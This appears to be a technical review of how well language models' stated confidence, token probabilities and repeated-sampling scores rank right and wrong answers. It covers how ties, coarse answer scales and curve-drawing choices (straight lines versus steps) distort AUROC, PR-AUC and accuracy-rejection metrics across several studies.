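Recent medical studies of closed models mostly test stated confidence without comparing it with a token score, and some don't measure ranking. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration errors of 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5 on medical exam questions. These errors are low, but GPT-4's error was also low, at 0.064, on the math problems where it gave every answer 100% confidence and so didn't rank them at all.

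High classification accuracy can mislead in the same way. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, a regression on stated confidence and question order correctly classified 86.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.0's answers as right or wrong, but its AUROC was only 0.589. Predicting "right" nearly every time gives high accuracy when most answers are right. Across the models tested, the regressions identified at most 1.9% of the wrong answers.

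Repeated sampling is the obvious alternative when log-probabilities are unavailable, but how much it helps varies by model. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared the first stated confidence with the share of repeated answers that agreed with the majority. For Gemini 3 Pro, AUROC was 0.532 with stated confidence and 0.790 with agreement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.706 with stated confidence and 0.668 with agreement, a difference well within the wide confidence intervals.

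Sampling can also supply class scores. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, the researchers could not see GPT-4o's token probabilities, so they counted how often it chose each option in ten answers to each question. For a yes/no question, this allows only eleven scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, while the models with visible probabilities in the same comparison had continuous scores.

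## Nine models on yes/no questions, and the effect of the answer scale

Stated confidence often gives fewer distinct scores than those eleven, even on a scale of 101 whole numbers. How much this harms a ranking depends on how the answers are spread over those few scores. The wording of the scale can change that spread.

Sun and colleagues measured ranking quality and the number of usable thresholds for nine models on three datasets of two-answer questions, with about 300 held-out questions per dataset. BoolQ contains general yes/no questions, PubMedQA contains biomedical ones, and MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, with "does not follow" as the positive class. The models include GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Two of the 27 model-dataset pairs were excluded because of malformed replies, leaving 25.

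### Good ranking with few thresholds

Sun and colleagues converted each stated confidence to a class score, so that "no, 0.95" became 0.05, and computed the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). They then normalized it to (PR-AUC − π)/(1 − π), where π is the share of positives. Normalization matters because 62–66% of the items are positive, so the raw PR-AUC can look good even when the ranking is weak. The raw values run from 0.78 to 0.98, but Llama 3.1 8B's 0.799 on MNLI, where π is 0.66, becomes 0.139/0.34, or 0.41. Across the 25 pairs, normalized PR-AUC averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.95.

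The choice of thresholds was much worse. The study assumes an operator who automates the cases where the model is confident and sends the rest to a person. A confident "no" is as useful as a confident "yes", so the operator sets a threshold on the larger of s and 1 − s, where s is the class score. Sun and colleagues count the distinct values of this quantity, rounded to four decimals, and call them acceptance levels. Stated confidence gave 1 to 13 levels, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58% of the cases shared a single level.

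The relevant count for AUROC and average precision is the number of distinct class scores. This can be up to twice the number of distinct acceptance levels, because class scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same acceptance level.

GPT-4o mini on MNLI is a good example of a strong ranking with almost no thresholds. It had an accuracy of 0.897 and a PR-AUC of 0.963, but only four class scores and two acceptance levels. The study doesn't list how many cases received each score. The invented counts below reproduce its accuracy, its positive rate and its PR-AUC:

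| Class score | Cases | Positives among them | Acceptance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 117 | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 69 | 61 | 0.85 |
| 0.15 | 56 | 15 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 5 | 0.95 |

Nearly all the positives are in the top two rows, so AUROC is high (0.928). But the operator can only choose between accepting the cases at 0.95, which automates 175 of the 300 with 8 errors (4.6%), and accepting everything, which gives 31 errors (10.3%). No threshold suits an operator who can tolerate a 7% error rate, or who has staff to check one case in five.

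As with the two-option medical questions, most of a good class ranking can come from the answer itself. If the model in the example had answered only "yes" or "no", the same calculation would give a PR-AUC of 0.954, so the stated confidence adds only 0.009. For the real pair, an accuracy of 0.897 implies that the answers alone would give a PR-AUC between 0.93 and 0.97, depending on how the errors divide between false alarms and misses.

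The high positive rate also makes the top group look better. In the invented counts, 97.5% of the cases at 0.95 are positive, but 51% would be if only 5% of all cases were positive.

### A constant score that gets 0.5

GPT-5 nano's self-reported confidence was nearly the same for every case. Its accuracy on each dataset equals the positive rate, so it evidently gave the positive answer almost every time. Such a score doesn't rank the cases, so its normalized PR-AUC should be 0, but the published PR-AUCs of 0.812, 0.830 and 0.811 normalize to 0.5.

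These values match (1 + π)/2, the area under a straight line from a precision of 1 at recall 0 to a precision of π at recall 1. Sun and colleagues therefore seem to have joined the points with straight lines, the method that Chen and colleagues criticized. Normalizing (1 + π)/2 gives 0.5 whatever the positive rate π. On this normalized measure, GPT-5 nano's constant score ranks above Llama 3.1 8B's varying score on MNLI.

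The published average is also slightly too high. Recomputing it from the results for each pair gives about 0.77, and counting GPT-5 nano's three constant scores as 0 lowers it to about 0.71. Most of the stronger models would still rank well. For the invented counts above, treating tied cases as a group lowers PR-AUC from 0.963 to 0.943.

The comparison with finer scores is more doubtful. Joining the curve's points with straight lines inflates the result for a score with few values, as Merdjanovska and colleagues warn for a related curve, but adds almost nothing for a score with hundreds. All the alternatives in the study are therefore at a disadvantage of perhaps 0.02, which is larger than many of the differences the study reports.

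### Token probabilities and ten queries

Sun and colleagues could read token logprobs for only two of the nine models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Using the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of stated confidence raised PR-AUC by 0.003 to 0.050. The true gain may be somewhat larger because of the straight lines drawn between points on the precision-recall curve. The probability scores had 24 to 91 acceptance levels. Rounding to four decimals reduced that number, since 65–94% of cases scored above 0.99.

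Temperature scaling spreads such scores out. It converts a probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant T fitted on labeled examples, and converts back. With T = 4, scores of 0.9991 and 0.9997 become 0.852 and 0.884. The order stays the same, so a system that stores exact thresholds would gain nothing, but a system that offers thresholds only in steps of 0.005 can now separate these two scores. At a 5% error limit, the share of cases the system with stepped thresholds could automate with GPT-4o mini rose from 0–5% to 63–75%.

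For models without visible probabilities, the study tried ten queries per case. In one version, the ten queries were paraphrases of the original question. In the other, they were sub-questions written for the dataset, such as how much the two MNLI sentences overlap in wording. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model that learns a weight for each input, combined the ten numbers into one class score. Here are the PR-AUCs for some of the pairs:

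| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Ten sub-questions | Ten paraphrases | Levels, stated / sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MNLI | 0.660 | 0.799 | 0.905 | 0.952 | 3 / 193 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MNLI | 0.723 | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.901 | 3 / 125 |
| GPT-4o mini, MNLI | 0.897 | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.912 | 2 / 228 |
| GPT-4o mini, BoolQ | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.971 | 7 / 228 |
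| Llama 3.1 8B, PubMedQA | 0.854 | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.790 | 10 / 161 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, PubMedQA | 0.906 | 0.953 | 0.667 | 0.960 | 6 / 105 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BoolQ | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 8 / 200 |

The number of levels rose, usually to more than 200, in every pair except the three with GPT-5 nano, and the largest tied group shrank from 58% of cases to 3%, but the ranking rarely improved. Sub-questions beat stated confidence in 4 of the 25 pairs. Paraphrases beat it in 9, five of those by less than 0.01. The confidence intervals for stated confidence are about 0.04 wide on average, so such small margins are little evidence of a better ranking.

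The clear gains were mostly in weaker models. For models above about 90% accuracy, PR-AUC fell by an average of 0.048. The straight lines may account for some of that loss, but the worst drops are far too large to be explained that way. On PubMedQA, GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.953 to 0.667 with sub-questions, close to the chance level of 0.622, but it scored 0.960 with paraphrases. The hand-written sub-questions probably caused this drop. Llama 3.1 8B got worse on PubMedQA with both methods.

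The regression also needs labeled cases. Sun and colleagues fitted it on up to about 525 per dataset and gave about 155 as the minimum for the sub-question method. An evaluator using the regression to test how well a closed model ranks cases would be measuring the model together with a small trained classifier.

Averaging the ten numbers requires no labels, but it did badly on MNLI, where PR-AUC was 0.462 with sub-questions and 0.587 with paraphrases. The first figure is well below the chance level of about 0.66, set by the 66% of cases that are positive, although Sun and colleagues describe it as near chance. The average therefore ranked many negative cases above positive ones. One reason is that a high score for "the second sentence follows from the first" is evidence for the negative class. The regression gives that sub-question a negative weight and reaches a PR-AUC of 0.912. It is less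 clear why paraphrases have this problem, since they are all meant to be versions of the same question.

Two MNLI cases show how the regression affects a tie. GPT-4o mini's stated confidence gave both a class score of 0.85, although only one was positive. Combining the sub-questions lowered the negative case to 0.088 and the positive one to 0.13. Sun and colleagues count this as one error corrected and one introduced, because both scores are now below 0.5. For AUROC, this pair has improved, because the positive case now ranks above the negative one and the pair counts as 1 instead of 0.5. The positive case's lower score may have worsened its ranking against other negatives.

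### Three decimals

PR-AUC fell for all six model-dataset pairs when Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimals, which would be the simplest way to get more levels. It fell from 0.968 to 0.822 for Llama 3.1 70B on MNLI and from 0.936 to 0.580 for GPT-4o mini on PubMedQA.

They conclude that the extra digits are noise, but noise can't be the whole explanation. If a model that used to write 0.95 now writes 0.951 or 0.948 at random, the digits reorder cases that were tied before, but a case near 0.95 still ranks above one at 0.85. In a large sample, the loss would be little more than the advantage that straight lines give to tied scores, which was 0.02 in the invented counts. GPT-4o mini lost 0.356 and fell below the chance level of 0.622.

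Something else must have changed. The model may have started to write the probability of "yes" instead of its confidence in its answer. Conversion would then turn a reply of "no, 0.050" into a class score of 0.950, placing it among the most confident positives. The request could also have changed the answers. An evaluator can check for the first by counting "no" answers with a number below 0.5, and for the second by comparing accuracy under the two prompts.

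Asking a model for a different kind of number can change its answers. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, asked MedGemma to sort images of colorectal tissue into nine types. Its top choice was right for 38% of the images when the prompt asked for the three most likely types and their probabilities, but for only 22% when the prompt asked for probabilities for all nine. A further test traced the drop to a sentence in the second prompt that forbade commentary, reasoning or a chosen answer. Evaluators often add such a sentence to make replies easier for a script to read.

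### How many levels a ranking needs

A score with few values can lose surprisingly little AUROC. Suppose a finer score splits the ties of a coarse one without reordering anything else. Let pⱼ be the share of positives at level j of the coarse score, nⱼ the share of negatives there, and Aⱼ the AUROC of the finer score within that level. Then

AUROC (fine) − AUROC (coarse) = Σ pⱼ × nⱼ × (Aⱼ − ½)

The product pⱼ × nⱼ is the share of all positive-negative pairs that tie at level j. Each of these pairs counted as half a point before the finer score broke the ties, and counts as Aⱼ on average afterwards. With sixteen equally used levels, only about one pair in sixteen is tied, so even a finer score that ordered those pairs with an AUROC of 0.6 would raise the overall AUROC by only about 0.006. If one level holds half of the positives and half of the negatives, a quarter of all pairs tie there,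 and the same finer score would add 0.025.

Sinhal and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. They built a confidence score from MedGemma's token probabilities that took 9,223 distinct values on about 10,000 images. Merging these values into 16 groups of equal size changed their ranking measure, accuracy averaged over all shares of images the model might handle, by only 0.001. The loss was measurable only with five groups or fewer.

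Using more distinct values can even make a score worse. A score built from MedGemma's stated probabilities took 16 values, and merging these into seven raised the measure from 0.433 to 0.448, so some of the model's distinctions were evidently worse than treating the values as tied.

A dozen or so levels are therefore enough for an evaluator who only needs AUROC, provided that no single level holds most of the cases. An operator who wants to automate exactly 70% of the cases needs more levels than that.

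### Round numbers on a 0–100 scale

The nine models in Sun and colleagues' study are mostly small or inexpensive. Dai (2026), in *Rescaling Confidence*, tested larger ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU, GSM8K and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The models stated answer confidence as a whole number, so the positives are correct answers. These are the results on the usual scale from 0 to 100:

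| Model | Commonest value | Share of the top three values | Distinct values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 0.74 |

The models used more distinct values than the models in Sun and colleagues' study, but three values accounted for 78–92% of the answers. The number of distinct values is therefore a poor guide to the number of ties.

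The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much the ties lower AUROC. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 78% of the time and stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers. For example, it could have stated 100 for 80.6% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. About 20% of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer would then tie at 100. A second score that ordered those pairs with an AUROC of 0.7 would raise the overall AUROC by 0.20 × 0.2, or 0.04.

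Models overuse round numbers in other tasks too. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that when models divided an investor's money between assets, 89–100% of the percentages were multiples of five, compared with the roughly 20% expected if they used all whole numbers equally. With web search, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family, so the rounding depends partly on how the model arrives at its number.

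Training a model against overconfidence doesn't necessarily spread out its stated confidence scores. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers. They then trained one of them, Qwen3 8B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more when its stated confidence was closer to the outcome. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise.

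Their explanation is that the model can only learn from numbers it tries. In their derivation, the push toward or away from a given confidence value is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability that the model writes the value, uᵢ is the expected reward for it, and J is the average reward. A value that the model writes once in a thousand times gets almost no push, however good it would be. The model shifts its weight among a few favorite numbers until they are right on average, which improves calibration but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the model on examples that used the whole range of confidence values equally. Only the provider of a closed model, or a customer with access to fine-tuning, could do this.

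### Scales from 0–20 to 3–38

Changing the answer scale requires only a different prompt, with no training. Dai varied the numbers at the two ends of the scale and kept the wording fixed, defining the lower end as "no confidence at all" and the upper end as "absolute certainty".

This comparison uses meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how well people tell signals from noise. Dai rescaled every confidence rating to 0–1 and counted it as high if it was above 0.9 or 0.95. This gives two rates, the share of right answers with high confidence and the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce those two rates. Dividing it by d′, the model's sensitivity on the task itself, gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 0 means confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means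 it carries all that the model's task performance would allow.

| Model | M-ratio, 0–100 | 0–20 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

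The 0–20 scale did best for all six models, and 0–5 did worse than 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 or 0–100. Raising the lower end from 0 to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 lowered the M-ratio sharply. The models kept writing numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range.

An evaluator gains nothing from an irregular scale and may have to discard some answers. On a scale from 3 to 38, GPT-5.2 gave multiples of five 58% of the time, although only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are multiples of five. Nearly 9% of its answers were clearly outside the range, as were 21% of Qwen3 30B's. Even changing the upper end from 100 to 97 slightly lowered every model's M-ratio.

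### Whether 0–20 ranks better

Dai reports AUROC only for the 0–100 scale, so the study doesn't show that 0–20 improves the ranking. Meta-d′ measured at a single confidence cutoff can rise even when the ranking of the answers doesn't change.

Suppose a model has three degrees of confidence and writes them differently on the two scales:

| Degree of confidence | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Written on 0–100 | Written on 0–20 |
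|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50% | 10% | 100 | 20 |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 95 | 18 |
| Lowest | 20% | 50% | 80 | 16 |

Both scales give the same order and an AUROC of 0.735. But an answer counts as high confidence only if its score is above 0.9, which includes 95 out of 100 but not 18 out of 20. On the 0–100 scale, 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones count as high confidence. On the 0–20 scale, the figures are 50% and 10%. A simple measure related to meta-d′ converts each rate to a position on the normal curve and takes the difference. This difference rises from 0.84 to 1.28 only because the middle group is no longer above the cut.

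The same effect probably exaggerates the damage from the 60–100 scale. An answer of 95 rescales to 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but to 35/40, or 0.875, on the 60–100 scale, so with a cutoff of 0.9 it changes from high to low confidence. The two models whose most common answer was 95, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, had the largest falls in M-ratio, at 0.23 each. If a model gave the same numbers under both prompts, its AUROC would not change.

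*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) avoids this weakness by using the AUROC for answer confidence, which is the area under the curve produced by applying every possible cut to the confidence score. Dai acknowledges that an analysis over all cuts would give a fuller picture.

The M-ratio gives another reason for doubt. For Llama 4 Scout, it rose from 0.76 to 0.83, but meta-d′ rose only from 1.52 to 1.55. Dividing meta-d′ by the M-ratio implies that d′ fell from 2.00 to 1.87, although the model's accuracy barely changed. Averaging over three datasets may explain part of this mismatch. The improvement in meta-d′ is small for most of the models, for instance 0.08 for GPT-5.2 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14).

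The models spread their answers more evenly on the 0–20 scale, which is the best reason to expect a real gain in ranking. Dai measured this by entropy, which is higher when a model uses more values more equally. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's entropy rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, or from about three equally common values to about seven. Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 1.95 to 3.02 bits, or from about four values to eight. Fewer pairs should therefore be tied. Whether AUROC rises depends on whether the new distinctions are informative. Entropy doesn't measure that, since random numbers would raise it too.

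Other studies of scales disagree about the best one, partly because they measure different things. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B did better on MMLU with numbers from 0 to 10, or with phrases such as "likely", than with numbers from 0 to 100. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared 0–1 and 0–100 for models that grade other models' answers and got its best calibration with 0–100. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the models' grades agreed most closely with human grades on a 0–5 scale and least closely on 0–10. In Dai's experiments, 0–5 did worse than 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100. The 2026 study measured how close the grades were in absolute terms, so shifting all the models' grades by the same amount would change its results but would not change AUROC.

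An evaluator with a few hundred labeled items can find out which prompt works better for a given model by running both on the same items and comparing AUROC, with half credit for ties. Each prompt takes one call per item. The comparison should also include accuracy, because a prompt that changes the model's answers also changes which ones are correct.

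## Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet: how the curve is drawn between few points

A score with few distinct values has few thresholds, so its curve has long gaps between points. For AUROC, giving ties half credit determines how to fill the gaps. Other curves have no settled rule, and the choice of how to fill them can move a method from first to last in a comparison.

Merdjanovska and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed one. The models sorted film reviews into two sentiments (SST-2) or five (SST-5), Yahoo questions into ten topics, and Amazon products into four degrees of match with a search query. The test sets had 872 to 8,604 items. All the scores measure confidence in the answer, so correct answers are the positives.

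### Accuracy after rejection

An accuracy-rejection curve plots a classifier's accuracy on the items it accepts against the share it rejects, with the items it is least sure of rejected first. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010) proposed it for medical classifiers that may decline doubtful cases. In one of the paper's simulations, a support vector machine was more accurate than a random forest when both classified every case (about 87% to 85%), but the random forest was more accurate once both could reject half the cases. The area under the curve, AUARC, is the same quantity that Shrivastava and colleagues called AUC, except that they plotted accuracy against coverage instead of rejection.

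On SST-2, Qwen's self-reported confidence took only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. One threshold rejects 23.6% of the reviews and leaves an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next rejects 39.7% and leaves 98.7%. An operator who needs 98% accuracy therefore has to reject 39.7% of the reviews. A straight line between the two points reaches 98% at a rejection rate of about 25.6%, but no threshold on Qwen's scores gives that rate.

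The operator could get close to that point by rejecting a random part of the tied group. Let c₁ be the coverage at the stricter threshold, A₁ the accuracy there, and q the accuracy within the tied group. Accepting a random part of the group, for a total coverage of c, gives an expected accuracy of

A(c) = q + (A₁ − q) × c₁/c

This curve lies slightly below the straight line, and on SST-2 it reaches 98% at a rejection rate of about 26.1%. So between two thresholds, the line only slightly overstates performance if the operator is willing to reject at random.

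A bigger problem is that Nadeem and colleagues end every curve at 100% accuracy, although a classifier that rejects everything has no accepted items from which to calculate accuracy. This did no harm in their experiments, which traced the curve through 500 rejection regions, but it does when most items share the top score. The last straight line then spans most of the chart and rises to 100%, even though identical scores cannot be used to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

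### From first place to last

Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated AUARC both with straight lines between points and with steps, which hold accuracy constant until the next real threshold. They compared five scores. One, sampling frequency, is the share of four repeated answers that agree with the most common one. Another, the two-guess method, asks the model for the two most likely labels and a probability for each, then uses the first label's probability as the score.

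| Score | Qwen, lines | Qwen, steps | Claude, lines | Claude, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frequency | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.814 | 0.703 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.795 | 0.775 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | not available | not available |

For Qwen, sampling frequency falls from first place to last when the points on the curve are no longer joined by straight lines. Token probability stays at 0.723 because it has almost no ties. With straight lines, the methods rank almost exactly in order of coarseness, with the coarsest score first.

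An invented example reproduces the fall. Suppose a model is right about 65% of the items. Its four samples agree on 80% of them, and it is right about 69% of those. The curve has points at rejection rates of 0 and 0.2, plus the conventional endpoint:

lines: 0.2 × (0.65 + 0.69)/2 + 0.8 × (0.69 + 1)/2 = 0.810

steps: 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.682

These are within 0.002 of the published figures. The last segment accounts for 0.124 of the 0.128 difference, so nearly all the inflation comes from the line to the artificial endpoint. With straight lines, a score that was the same for every item would have an even larger area, (1 + 0.65)/2 or about 0.83, and would have ranked first in the comparison. The same artifact raised the area under the precision-recall curve for GPT-5 nano's constant score.

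The straight lines come from scikit-learn's *auc*, a general function that joins any set of points this way. Researchers use it because scikit-learn has dedicated functions for AUROC and average precision but none for AUARC. Merdjanovska and colleagues found this use of *auc* in the public code of several earlier studies.

They also criticize software that puts tied items in random order, because this approximates straight lines. That is true between thresholds but not within the top group, where random order keeps the expected accuracy flat instead of raising it to 100% as a straight line does. In the example, random ordering gives 0.686, close to the stepwise 0.682 and far from 0.810. Earlier results that used random ordering are therefore much less inflated than those that used *auc*. In *B-CARE*, Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) calculate the random-order average exactly by spreading the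 errors in each tied group evenly. This is the natural counterpart of half credit. It seems the fairest way to compare rankings, but steps are better for showing an operator which thresholds exist.

### Why AUROC keeps the straight line

Replacing lines with steps would not correct AUROC in the same way. The ends of the ROC curve are real operating points, flagging nothing and flagging everything, and its straight lines only give ties half credit. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on predicting where species live, notes that the area under these lines equals the Mann–Whitney statistic, another name for the count over pairs.

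Average precision already uses steps, but AUROC does not, even in the results of Merdjanovska and colleagues. In the example above, the four samples agree on 85% of the right answers and 71% of the wrong ones. Half credit for ties gives an AUROC of 0.570, while steps would give 0.85 × 0.29, or about 0.25. The published AUROC for sampling frequency is 0.573, so Merdjanovska and colleagues must have used half credit. Their finding about AUARC is therefore no reason to distrust AUROCs computed with standard software.

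### Stated confidence ahead of token probability

The methods rank in yet another order by AUROC. The last column gives the number of input and output tokens for Qwen without reasoning, relative to asking for the label alone.

| Score | Qwen | Qwen, reasoning | Claude | Claude, reasoning | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two guesses | 0.689 | 0.682 | 0.710 | 0.732 | 2.3× |
| Stated confidence, mean of four | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.719 | 6.8× |
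| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 1.7× |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.529 | not available | not available | 1.0× |
| Sampling frequency | 0.573 | 0.622 | 0.579 | 0.569 | 4.0× |

Stated confidence beat token probability by 0.038 on Qwen, whereas token probability led by at least 0.14 for every model on medical licensing questions. How the study computed token probability probably explains part of the reversal. Exam answers are single letters, but some of these labels run to several tokens, and Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged the logprobs over all of them. Once a model has written "Society", the rest of "Society & Culture" is nearly certain. If the three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.99 and 0.99, the label scores 0.79 and ranks above a one-token label with a probability of 0.75, even though the model was less sure of the longer label.

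They also didn't divide by the total probability of all permitted labels, a step that had raised AUROC considerably for Xie and colleagues. Sabbaghan and Caragea did normalize, when deciding whether a text supports or opposes something, and token probability had an average AUROC of 0.719 across three open models and four datasets. The tasks differ, so this is only a hint that the method matters.

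The token probabilities also come from a different prompt, which asks only for a label, while the prompt for the stated numbers asks for a label and a confidence. The two prompts can produce different answers, in which case the two AUROCs measure rankings of different mistakes. The result comes from one model, and the study gives no confidence intervals. The result shows that token probability doesn't always rank better, but it isn't enough to recommend stated confidence over a carefully computed token score.

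Even within this study, AUROC and AUARC rank the two methods differently. Token probability has a lower AUROC than stated confidence but a higher stepwise AUARC (0.723 versus 0.713). Stepwise AUARC penalizes ties, while AUROC gives them half credit, and AUARC also depends on accuracy. If tied answers were put in random order, stated confidence would have an AUARC between 0.713 and 0.758, so it might beat token probability on that metric too.

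With reasoning turned on, Qwen's token probability drops to 0.529, almost chance, as one would expect if the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes the label. Stated confidence hardly changes, perhaps because it can still reflect doubts that came up in the reasoning.

### Repeated sampling as a score

When a model answers without reasoning, sampling frequency is a rough estimate of the label's token probability. If the model assigns a label a probability of 0.97, four samples will all produce that label 89% of the time (0.97⁴). At 0.999, they will do so 99.6% of the time. Two items with these probabilities will therefore usually tie at four out of four, although their token probabilities would separate them. Sampling also requires four responses, while reading the token probability requires only one.

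A fifth sample doesn't help much. Sabbaghan and Caragea took five samples, and the disagreement among them had an average AUROC of 0.562, compared with 0.719 for token probability.

Sampling makes more sense for a reasoning model, because each run can follow a different line of thought. With reasoning, sampling's score rose to 0.622 for Qwen, well above that of token probability, but stayed near 0.57 for Claude. Closed models don't provide token probabilities, so the relevant comparison for Claude is with stated confidence, which ranked answers much better at less than half the cost.

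Votes are more useful when the runs differ more. In a study of security requirements, Perez-Acuna and colleagues pooled 24 runs from four models, using several prompts and settings. They scored each of 183 candidate requirements by the number of runs that proposed it. This score separated valid requirements from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.699 for the best single configuration. Many candidates still tied because exactly one run had proposed them. Weighting each vote by its model's reliability broke some of these ties and raised AUROC to 0.869, though they estimated the weights from expert labels on the same candidates.

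Averaging four stated numbers breaks ties better than counting four labels. Replies of 95, 95, 90 and 95 average 93.75, a value the model would rarely give in a single reply. But asking for two guesses gave a slightly higher AUROC in three of the four columns at about a third of the cost, so it is the better first choice for a closed model.

### Reading the digits behind a stated 95

When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the digits it could have written instead. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to turn the stated number into a continuous score:

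score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where both sums run over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose that a model about to write the tens digit gives "9" a probability of 0.80, "8" 0.15 and "7" 0.05. It writes "9", and then gives "5" a probability of 0.70, "0" 0.20 and "8" 0.10. The tens contribute 72 + 12 + 3.5 = 87.5 and the units 3.5 + 0 + 0.8 = 4.3, for a score of 91.8. Another answer with a stated confidence of 95 might score 94.6, and the two would no longer tie.

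The formula wrongly treats the two digits as independent. The units probabilities apply only after a "9" and might have been different after an "8". An exact calculation would need the units probabilities after every possible tens digit, but an interface returns them only for the digit the model wrote. The error is at most nine points times the total probability of the other tens digits, or 1.8 points here, and will usually be far smaller.

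A confidence of 100 is more troublesome because the formula has no hundreds digit. If a model splits its probability between 95 and 100, the formula counts a "1" in the first position as 10. With a probability of 0.7 on "9" and 0.3 on "1", followed by a "5" with probability 1, the score would be 71, even though both candidates are at least 95. Qwen never stated 100 on SST-2, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 68% of its answers in Dai's tests. An evaluator could avoid the problem by capping the scale at 99. The formula also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token.

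The new score had between 630 and 2,227 distinct values per dataset, compared with at most 12 for stated confidence. On SST-2, the operator who needs 98% accuracy would have to reject 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%. Stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The main benefit is therefore a wider choice of thresholds, while the ranking improves only slightly. The method needs logprobs, so it can't be used with Claude. Merdjanovska and colleagues offer no equivalent for models that withhold them.

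### What ties cost in B-CARE

Sabbaghan and Caragea measured directly how much AUROC a coarse score loses through its ties. In B-CARE, one model labels a text as for, against or neutral toward a target, such as face masks. A second model, the verifier, rates the evidence for each label from 0 to 3 without seeing the first model's choice. The risk that the choice is wrong is

risk = evidence for the strongest other label − evidence for the chosen label

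If the first model chose "against" and the verifier rates the evidence 3 for "against", 1 for "for" and 0 for "neutral", the risk is 1 − 3 = −2. The risk can take only seven values, from −3 to 3. The positives are the wrong labels, because the purpose is to find errors for human review. B-CARE needs only text from both models, so it works with closed models.

Because the verifier, Llama 3.3 70B, is an open model, B-CARE could be compared with a finer score, one minus the probability that Llama gave to the chosen label. On 800 tweets about COVID-19, this finer score took about 790 distinct values. B-CARE gave roughly half of the tweets the same score, −3, and left between 21% and 24% of all pairs of a wrong and a right label tied.

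Llama's probability ordered those tied pairs with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. The formula for splitting the ties of a coarse score then gives the part of the gap between the two scores that comes from ties, and the other pairs make up the rest:

| Labeling model | AUROC, seven values | AUROC, probability | Gap from tied pairs | Gap from other pairs | Seven values, ties broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
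| Phi-4 | 0.720 | 0.815 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.789 |
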